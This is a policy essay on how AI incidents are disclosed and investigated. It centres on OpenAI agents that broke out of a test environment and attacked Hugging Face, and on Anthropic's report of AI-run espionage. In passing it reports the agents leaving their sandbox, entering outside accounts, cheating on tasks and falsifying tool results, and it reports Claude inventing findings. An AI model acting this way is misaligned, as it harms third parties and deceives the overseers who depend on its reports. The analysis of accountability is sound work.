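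Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points in each operation. The company had noticed the activity in September, banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It also argued that defenders needed the same capabilities.

This case differed from the one in July 2026 because people had directed the attack and Anthropic had not been running the model itself. But publicity served the company in a similar way. Anthropic had to admit that its safeguards had failed, but it could also present Claude as good enough for a foreign intelligence operation and itself as the company that caught the spies. The organisations that could have contradicted it were anonymous and had little reason to identify themselves as victims of espionage.

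Several security researchers objected to what Anthropic left out. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that it had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or digital fingerprints of malicious files that defenders use to look for the same attacker. Without them, nobody outside Anthropic could search for further victims or test the attribution to China. Beaumont also thought existing defences would probably catch the ordinary open-source tools the group had used. Dan Tentler, a security specialist, doubted that the attack was as automated as Anthropic claimed and asked why attackers could so easily get the models to comply when everyone else found them frustrating.

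Anthropic's announcement first said that the AI made thousands of requests per second, which made the attack sound far faster than it was. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", but the correction did not provide the missing indicators.

Anthropic also included facts that weakened its own story. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work, so people had to check its results. A company interested only in advertising would probably have left this out. Sharing indicators privately can also make sense, since publishing them can warn the attackers or expose a victim.

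By July 2026, OpenAI's models were attacking Hugging Face with nobody directing them, which makes the capability easier to believe but does not confirm the 80 to 90% figure for an operation ten months earlier. Anthropic's estimate could be checked only against its own logs and the victims' records, and the company did not explain its method in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Its readers mostly had to trust it, unlike FireEye's readers, who could verify the most important part of FireEye's account on their own computers.

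### How vulnerability disclosure limits boasting

Software vendors and the researchers who find flaws in their products have for decades had interests that partly align and partly conflict. The researcher wants credit for finding a flaw, and the vendor wants credit for fixing it. But the researcher wants the flaw to look serious, while the vendor usually wants it to look minor. Either might also prefer to delay disclosure, the vendor to avoid embarrassment and the researcher to keep a paying client happy.

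Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw privately and gives the vendor time to fix it before publishing. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which often acts as an intermediary, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. If the vendor repairs the flaw in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so users can install the update. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team generally publishes anyway, so the vendor cannot keep the flaw secret just by working slowly.

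In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor and product it affects and when the deadline expires. It withholds the technical details because they could help attackers. Outsiders can then learn that a flaw exists, and ask about it, long before the details are published.

Most publicly disclosed flaws also receive a number in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The number shows that the researcher's account and the vendor's concern the same flaw, so people can compare them. It also makes an old flaw harder to announce as a new discovery.

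The CVSS scoring system then rates severity from 0 to 10. Scorers answer fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over the internet and whether the attacker needs an account first. Under version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a system without help from a user typically scores 9.8. If the attacker must already have administrator privileges, the same flaw scores 7.2. A researcher can still call it "devastating" without mentioning that requirement, but readers can see it in the scorers' answers.

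These safeguards are imperfect. Many vendors can issue CVE numbers and scores for their own products, so an interested party often makes the first judgment. Independent scorers also make mistakes. In 2023 the US government's vulnerability database gave a score of 9.8 to an old bug in curl, a common program for transferring data. Curl's lead developer objected that the bug was not a security flaw, and the database reduced the score to 3.3. He could say exactly what was wrong with the rating because the criteria were public. Bug-bounty contracts can also undermine the deadlines by forbidding researchers to publish without the vendor's consent. Uber's agreements show how far a company can abuse this secrecy.

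### Which rules could carry over to AI incidents?

Deadlines would be the easiest cybersecurity practice to apply to AI incidents. A developer that links its model to a break-in could have a few days to tell the victim and a longer fixed period to publish what happened. The deadline for telling the victim should run from when the developer has good evidence of its role, not from when it finishes investigating. Under such a rule, OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare attack would have been a clear breach of duty. If details might help other attackers, the developer could first publish a short notice, like Project Zero's, and give the full account later.

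A shared identifier for each incident would also help, and would take little effort. The perpetrator, the victim and outside researchers could publish separately under the same number, and later corrections would stay attached to the first account. It would have kept automated databases from counting the hijacked German-language wiki twice.

Severity scores need more adaptation because CVSS rates flaws rather than incidents. A score for an AI incident could cover how many outside systems the model entered, what level of access it gained, how long it operated, and how much human help it had. The developer's conduct needs separate entries, such as when staff first saw warning signs and whether the model had its usual safeguards. Combining everything into one number would let a company use a high score to advertise its model. With separate entries, a report of an impressive attack would also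 include the fact that staff had let the test continue.

Two further rules follow from the cases of concealment and publicity. Contracts between a perpetrator and a victim should not be able to stop either party from giving information to regulators. A developer that publicizes an attack should release indicators that others can use, or give them to a trusted intermediary and explain why they must stay private.

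None of this would fully solve the problem Delangue faced when he asked for OpenAI's traces. A researcher who finds a software flaw can threaten to publish because he has the proof, and anyone with a copy of the program can usually repeat his test. The victim of an AI incident cannot threaten to publish the developer's internal records, because it does not have them.

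## Who can establish the facts and assign responsibility if the victim does not complain?

A victim usually contributes four things to a legal case: a complaint that alerts the police, records of what happened, losses that determine the compensation, and a lawsuit that can force the other side to hand over documents. Hugging Face provided the first two by reporting the intrusion to the FBI before it knew the source and later publishing technical evidence. But it chose not to sue, so OpenAI could keep its internal records private unless someone else could demand them.

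### Has Hugging Face claimed damages?

Hugging Face has not publicly claimed or waived damages. On July 31, Delangue said his company would not take legal action at this time, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* His request for $100 million in computing power was not a legal claim, although The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* called it an invoice.

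Hugging Face can still decide to sue until July 2028, because civil claims under the federal hacking law expire two years after the attack or the discovery of the damage. If the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face goes through before then, Nvidia will decide whether to sue one of its own large customers.

Delangue's remark that he saw no malicious intent has little legal effect, because prosecutors decide whether to bring charges and the hacking law does not require malice. When a CBS News interviewer asked him what the FBI was doing, he said only that his company had reported the attack to the authorities, as it had to.

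### Whose intent counts?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. It also covers anyone who intentionally gains such access and "recklessly causes damage". The models obtained information from Hugging Face without authorization. But courts look for intent in people and companies, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the models to enter Hugging Face. The staff had set them to attack test targets.

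*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that the recklessness provision could still apply, because a company may be disregarding a known risk if it switches off safeguards, gives a capable model hacking tasks and leaves it a limited connection to the outside world. But recklessness in this provision concerns the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

Their precedents don't remove this difficulty. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and done damage without further direction from him. But he had written it to enter other people's computers. In a 2021 case, Porsche had deliberately sent the software update that its customers complained about, whereas OpenAI had tried, however badly, to keep its models away from other people's computers.

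A prosecutor could instead argue willful blindness, under which someone who deliberately avoids confirming a fact can be treated as knowing it. The law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) treats an agent whose actions nobody intended or expected as the hardest case to prosecute, but adds that ignored warnings or disabled safeguards could change the analysis. OpenAI had disabled safeguards, and its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and move through the company's own network in June. This may not be enough, because the Supreme Court's 2011 standard requires that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Staff who had seen these incidents did not necessarily expect an attack on an outside organization.

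Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that a criminal case was unlikely to succeed. In his view, OpenAI would have to be "substantially certain the crime would occur" and go ahead anyway. The evidence for that would be in OpenAI's internal messages, not in Hugging Face's server logs, so Hugging Face could not have supplied it even if it had complained.

A victim can also help to prove knowledge by objecting. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped through customers' Amazon accounts. According to Alston & Bird, the court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some claims, largely because the agent had continued after Amazon expressly withdrew permission. The case is on appeal, and the court's order is on hold. Hugging Face had no opportunity to object before July's attack, but if a victim publicly forbids a developer's agents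 to return, a second intrusion is harder to excuse.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order did not change the requirement that prosecutors prove intent. Britain's Computer Misuse Act similarly requires "intent to secure access", as HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains.

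### What negligence law could reach

A negligence claim does not require proof of intent. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and caused a loss for which the law allows compensation. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also permits civil suits but excludes claims for negligently designed software, so a negligence case would have to rest mainly on state law.

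Hugging Face could plausibly argue that OpenAI was careless, because OpenAI resumed its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal service. Proving a recoverable loss could be harder, because Hugging Face's costs were probably mostly staff time, investigation and repairs, and US courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has pointed out that a company is liable when an employee breaks into another firm's systems, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. California has narrowed this gap with a recent law that, according to Alston & Bird, generally prevents a company from escaping civil liability solely because its AI acted autonomously. Under that law, OpenAI could not simply blame the models, but a claimant would still have to prove the rest of the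 case.

Some people want strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its agents cause no matter how careful it was. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would put advanced AI in the same legal category as activities such as blasting. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) identifies the choice between strict liability and a reasonable-precautions standard as a core dispute, and notes that several companies may share responsibility for one agent.

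Strict liability would compensate victims more reliably but might reveal less. In a negligence trial, the warnings of May and June would be central evidence. Under strict liability, OpenAI could owe the same damages without anyone having to prove what its staff knew. A negligence case might also reveal little, because the parties can settle before trial and keep the terms confidential.

The threat of a lawsuit can still lead companies to keep better records. Both law firms advise companies to document their safeguards and who approved changes to them. Cohen and colleagues recommend this as a defense against claims of recklessness, but an investigator could use the same documents to learn who made the decision.

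### Other firms and users

Parties other than Hugging Face could also bring claims. The models entered four accounts on other services, and those services and account holders have their own records and possibly losses. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) cites a Reuters report that one of the account holders was a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. In August, Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) said that the disclosure of details about these services was the last thing OpenAI needed.

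The owners of copied material might also have claims. *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* (Ritti, 2026) reports that the agents' downloading of private code and data raises intellectual property questions, especially since some of the material became public. An ordinary Hugging Face user who had to replace an access token would have a weaker case, because federal courts require a concrete injury.

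These potential claimants matter even if none wins, because they neither published the joint account nor gained from its argument for open models, and so have less reason to protect it. But a small firm with little damage also has little reason to pay lawyers, and it may not want customers to know that its password was exposed.

### Congress, the FTC and the states

Officials can demand records without the victim's support. On July 31, Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, sent OpenAI a letter about its guardrails and test environments. They cited a Business Insider story headlined "The Latest OpenAI Drama Made Chinese AI the Hero". So the flattering version of GLM-5.2's role reached Congress within ten days of OpenAI's post.

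Congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI for logs from the incidents. The company replied on August 31 by referring him to published material, including its Black Hat talk, its blog post and the METR and Redwood study. Casar wrote back that this was insufficient and that the logs were still missing.

On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry through the disaster-management subcommittee he chairs. He gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and provide documents (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In his letter, he accused OpenAI of having seen its agents misbehave and "let the evaluations continue anyway" (International Business Times, *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing*, 2026). The events he listed match OpenAI's August report, so much of his case came from the company's own disclosures. Hawley also complained that the company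 had "redacted many important details" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack*).

Senator Richard Blumenthal sent his own questions the same day, with a September 24 deadline. They covered earlier containment failures and the restrictions on outside investigators, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. A senator's letter has no legal force, so a committee has to issue a subpoena to compel an answer. Before either deadline, the San Francisco news site Mission Local wrote that members of Congress had demanded key records "to little avail".

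The FTC has stronger tools. In September, a spokesperson confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to AP's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, on October 14. According to details from Curi's source, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, and the agency plans to make executives testify.

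Combining marketing and incident records is promising because it lets an investigator compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew that day, which is how the SEC exposed the energy traders. The FTC's probe also makes concealment riskier, since Uber's security chief was convicted of obstructing an earlier FTC investigation.

The agency can also investigate organizations other than the developers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation includes METR, which has seen transcripts that OpenAI has not published. An official demand to METR might produce evidence without OpenAI's consent, but the possibility of such demands could also make developers less willing to give outsiders access.

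State attorneys general have similar powers. In August, Iowa's Brenna Bird led 15 states in a letter to OpenAI. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), they demanded transparency and accountability and told the company to preserve its records and not to punish whistleblowers. The letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) cites Reuters and Tom's Hardware for its account of the attack.

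Alabama went further on August 24, when its attorney general subpoenaed all potentially relevant documents. The office is investigating whether OpenAI violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI responded that it would share its technical report with the relevant authorities, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also announced an investigation.

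The FTC and Alabama are relying on consumer protection law, which fits the break-in awkwardly because the models attacked a company rather than a customer who had relied on OpenAI's promises. Investigators may collect the right documents and still find no violation, in which case much of what they learn could stay confidential. Elected officials also benefit from publicity. In its press release, Alabama calls the event an "AI lab leak" and accuses OpenAI of having "unleashed" the model, which overstates what the record shows.

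### The three dismissed researchers

Employees know what their colleagues saw and said, which is the evidence Hugging Face lacked. The New York Times relied on employees for its report on the ignored security warnings. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom Forlini connects with the investigation of the Hugging Face hack.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term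 interests. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reports that all three consider the official reasons pretexts.

OpenAI denies this. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what they had shared.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. Incident files can describe unrepaired flaws and contain other companies' data, so OpenAI has good reasons to restrict them. But a company can also enforce a real rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. There is no evidence that the three revealed any particular fact about the break-in, or that OpenAI suppressed one.

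OpenAI's remaining staff have now heard that contact with an outside investigator can get someone fired, whatever the company's reasons were. The three said the company's communications about their dismissal had already discouraged people from speaking openly. In the earlier invented example, employees had a 10% chance of leaking a hidden warning. If fear cut that to 5%, the total chance of a leak through employees, journalists and other victims would fall from about 19% to 14%. But the dismissals also gave three knowledgeable people less reason to protect OpenAI, and they went public within days.

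California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects some whistleblowers, but it might not have helped here. It covers employees who work on the most serious safety risks when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. METR, a private nonprofit, is not on that list. Legislators also removed contractors from the protection, according to a California Assembly analysis. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* notes that AI companies often have more contractors than employees.

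### What the reporting laws require

A reporting duty could bring out facts without a victim complaining or an employee coming forward. One test of such a duty is whether it would have revealed that the models had used an account belonging to another company's customer, the one fact that both companies clearly knew on July 21 and left out. A second test is whether it would have revealed OpenAI's warnings from May and June, which Hugging Face did not know about.

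California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury or, for catastrophes, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

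Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told legislators on August 10 that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", 16 days before OpenAI and the METR and Redwood team published their main reports. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought that the breach might meet the deception requirement but that too little was known about whether the agents had hidden their conduct. The later finding that agents had falsified tool results strengthens the case that it met this requirement. The catastrophic-risk requirement would still be hard to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

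Even if the incident had been reportable, the public would not have learned much from the report. The company has to give little more than the date and a short description, which could easily have left out the third-party account, and the report is exempt from public-records requests. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, so the account's owner could have reported this one, but the state would have applied the same high threshold.

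The law also prohibits developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban could in principle cover a selective account, but according to the Assembly analysis, legislators exempted reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act defines reportable incidents in the same way, as does Illinois's SB 315. New York gives developers 72 hours to report to the state after determining that an incident has occurred, but its law does not take effect until January 2027. An earlier version would have covered events that showed an increased risk of harm but had not yet caused any, including models acting without a user's request, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. That wording might have covered the May and June warnings. The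 final definition does not require developers to report such events, so the shorter deadline does not apply to them.

**The European Union.** The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. If the five days ran from July 20, when OpenAI linked its models to the attack, the report would have been due by July 25.

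OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara. Because the code calls for information about victims and the chain of events, a full report should have mentioned the third-party account. But the Commission does not routinely publish these reports, so the EU reporting duty can inform a regulator without correcting the public account. For example, OpenAI also reported the German-language wiki incident to the Commission, but the public learned of it from independent researchers.

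American officials might benefit indirectly. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements.

In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Hoefer reports that it put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for telling federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. A process this broad could cover the third-party account, but that won't be clear until officials specify what a report must contain and what happens to a company that leaves something out.

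The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published federal guidance that same month. By Hoefer's account, it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. The definition applies even if the incident affects nobody outside the company. It therefore appears to cover the agents' internet access in May and their movement through OpenAI's network in June, which the state laws did not cover.

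The guidance also calls for companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and strengthen controls before restarting a system. OpenAI might have handled the restart on July 7 differently if it had followed that advice. But the guidance is voluntary, so a company that wanted to hide an incident could ignore it.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Made public? | Would it have revealed the third-party account? |
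|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Serious harm, or deception showing greater catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Individual reports stay confidential | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same definition | 72 hours, from 2027 | State government | Not automatically | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incident | Five days for a serious cyber breach | AI Office | Not automatically | Probably to regulators, not the public |
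| White House process | Breaches, hacks and other model incidents | "Immediately" | Federal officials | Undecided | Possibly to officials |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Control incidents and near misses | None binding | The three agencies | Not automatically | Only if the company chose to report it |

In July, Toner said that no existing policy would have forced the companies to disclose the incident. That was true of public disclosure, but EU rules required reporting to regulators.

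### How GovAI would close the gaps

The brief makes seven recommendations, two of which address the main failure in July. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. If OpenAI had been required to report the May 26 internet access within California's 15-day deadline, the state would have known by June 10, a month before the attack, early enough that it could have helped. A report on the June 27 warning would have been due on July 12, too late to help, but a 72-hour deadline would have moved it to June 30.

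Another recommendation is to develop more reliable ways to identify whose agent caused an incident. Hugging Face did not know for days who had attacked it, and the researchers who found the wiki had to rely partly on account names. A victim that can identify the perpetrator does not have to wait for the developer to come forward before deciding whether to speak.

GovAI would also specify which data developers must preserve. This would make Delangue's request for traces more useful, because a regulator cannot obtain records that a company has deleted. Developers would have to plan repairs, regulators would check that the repairs were made, and other companies would be told what was learned. The brief recommends mandatory independent investigations for serious cases.

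None of this guarantees publicity, which also depends on who is informed. A regulator that knows about the third-party account can ask whether its owner has been told. Once told, the owner can speak publicly, even if both companies prefer not to. A legal duty to notify every affected organisation would inform the owner more directly than a longer report to the government.

Mission Local reports that OpenAI, which opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, now wants SB 53 strengthened. Scott Wiener, who sponsored the vetoed 2024 bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Delangue has also called for mandatory disclosure, so both companies favor some wider duty to disclose, though they may disagree about how much companies should have to reveal.

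### The case against wider duties

Regulators could receive more reports than they can read. OpenAI reviewed billions of past runs for earlier incidents. If one run in a million produced a reportable near miss, every billion runs would yield 1,000 reports, and a serious warning might be among hundreds of trivial ones. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the state never meant SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI firm.

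This argument supports a careful threshold, but not California's present one, which excluded the most serious known incident of its kind. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine safety-critical industries and discusses how mandatory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels. For example, a regulator could require individual reports when an agent enters an outside system and accept periodic summaries of lesser failures. Arnold and Llerena favor periodic reporting for many events, partly because it costs less and leaves engineers free to deal with an emergency.

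A detailed report of an unrepaired flaw would also help other attackers if it leaked, and a single government database holding many such reports would be an attractive target. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report once the company has resolved the incident, with clear rules on confidentiality. These protections are reasonable, but they can leave the public relying on the joint account for longer.

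A duty to report what a company knows may discourage it from finding out. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment triggers reporting, a company has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. Hoefer adds that a candid report would show what engineers knew and when, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident.

GovAI proposes testing safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection for early and honest reports. A safe harbor could prevent a plaintiff from using the report itself in court while leaving the underlying emails and logs open to subpoena. If it protected those records too, a company could report an incident mainly to shield the evidence from subpoena.

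## What could an independent investigation body fix?

An independent investigation body would put someone other than the company in charge of finding out what happened, which reporting laws and safe harbors don't do. Reporting laws give officials the company's own account, and safe harbors encourage the company to be candid. An investigation body would have legal power to collect evidence and publish findings without the consent of those involved. OpenAI's reviewers in 2026 had no such power. They worked inside the company at its invitation, on terms it had accepted.

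### The reviewers OpenAI engaged

In July, OpenAI promised "a thorough review along with external advisors", overseen by its Safety and Security Committee (Fortune, 2026). One adviser was CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company. In the introduction to its technical report, OpenAI wrote that it had engaged CrowdStrike and others to "validate key findings" and suggest improvements. OpenAI did not state there what it paid them, what they could see or whether they could publish. It also did not state which findings CrowdStrike checked or whether CrowdStrike disagreed with any.

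Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, published the terms they worked under. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the company twice invited them back to see more data. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could request records but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the prototype that had done most of the hacking.

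The agreement, dated July 29, listed seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. It was a fair question, and the test had contributed. Agents could not solve an estimated 30 to 40% of the ExploitGym tasks by the intended method, and impossible tasks led them to look for ways to cheat. But this finding also shifts some attention from OpenAI to the people who designed the test.

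The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded the earlier incidents, how training had produced the behaviour and whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. The investigators therefore could not ask why staff had let the test continue on June 27.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. In return, the team could state at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation, and it reported that OpenAI had not. After OpenAI commented on the draft, the team also made changes to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Authors often accept such edits, and there is no sign that these changed a finding. But they gave OpenAI, the perpetrator, a say in the report's emphasis,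 and critics of the joint account were disputing that account's emphasis.

### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (which studies what happens inside models as they compute).

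The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For the other two projects, it uses OpenAI's descriptions as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Size or length | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people, four months | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or other proof to publish what employees say |
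| Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. OpenAI can also request redactions. Transluce keeps editorial control, can report which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

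These terms would have been a serious obstacle in July. The main attacker was an internal-only model, so an assessor under Transluce's agreement could not have published results about it. Apollo's terms would have made it hard for Apollo to reveal a warning it had heard about only from staff, because OpenAI would have had to confirm the warning formally or Apollo would have had to establish it some other way. If OpenAI had refused, Apollo could have said so and explained how the refusal limited its conclusions. OpenAI also cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

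Critics compared the program with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few employees are likely to come forward on those terms after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom said he was fired for his contact with METR.

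OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered its access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training".

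Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily brought in credible groups, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. That conclusion seems right. The assessors may well find problems before a model causes harm, but they are evaluating models and safeguards, and none of them is responsible for establishing what managers knew before an incident.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Coordinated disclosure gives software vendors time to do the same, but usually with a deadline.

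### How the NTSB investigates

One reader, commenting on a copy of Wijk and colleagues' report on LessWrong, criticised OpenAI for its terms, not the investigators for accepting them. The reader wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", and a law requiring both if companies would not agree.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency with about 400 staff. The president nominates its five board members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The agency investigates all civil aviation accidents in the United States, and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, which the recipients can reject. It cannot write regulations or punish companies for causing a crash.

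An airline must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident and preserve the wreckage, recordings and relevant records until investigators take custody of them. For a major crash, the NTSB sends a team within hours under an investigator-in-charge. Its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies, but the FBI takes the lead if the attorney general finds signs of an intentional crime.

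The investigator-in-charge then chooses the parties. Under the party system, manufacturers, airlines and unions can lend technical experts to the investigation if they follow its rules. They may not send lawyers, insurers or anyone representing claimants. The experts help collect and check the facts in working groups on subjects such as engines or crew performance, each led by an NTSB investigator. The NTSB accepts their help because it could not employ enough people who know every aircraft as well as its maker does.

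The NTSB can obtain evidence even when the parties don't volunteer it. Its investigators can enter the accident site, inspect and copy records, and test equipment. It can also subpoena documents and witnesses, and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoenas.

About 30 days after an accident, the NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report of the known facts. Later it opens a public file of factual reports, interviews and test results, and sometimes holds a hearing. Parties can review the facts for accuracy and propose their own findings, but they do not help write the analysis. The board members vote on the probable cause, often more than a year after the accident.

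During an NTSB investigation, a party may not release information from it without the board's approval. Federal law also bars anyone from using the board's final report in a lawsuit for damages. Claimants can still use the investigators' factual reports and demand the company's own records. A safe harbor for AI incident reports could work the same way.

### When Tesla and Boeing spoke too soon

In March 2018 a Tesla Model X drove into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, and the driver died. Tesla was a party to the investigation, but a week after the crash it wrote in a blog post that the driver had received several visual warnings and one audible warning "earlier in the drive". It added that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before impact.

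In April the NTSB removed Tesla as a party for releasing information that investigators had not yet verified. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw because the rules prevented it from informing the public. Tesla still had to provide evidence but could no longer take part in the investigation.

The NTSB's preliminary report in June confirmed what Tesla had written about the warnings and the driver's hands. It also showed that the warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash, and that the car had accelerated from 62 to about 71 miles per hour in the last three seconds. Tesla had selected true facts that implicated the driver, who had died and could not object. Almost two years after the crash, the NTSB blamed both Autopilot's steering and the driver's inattention in its final conclusion.

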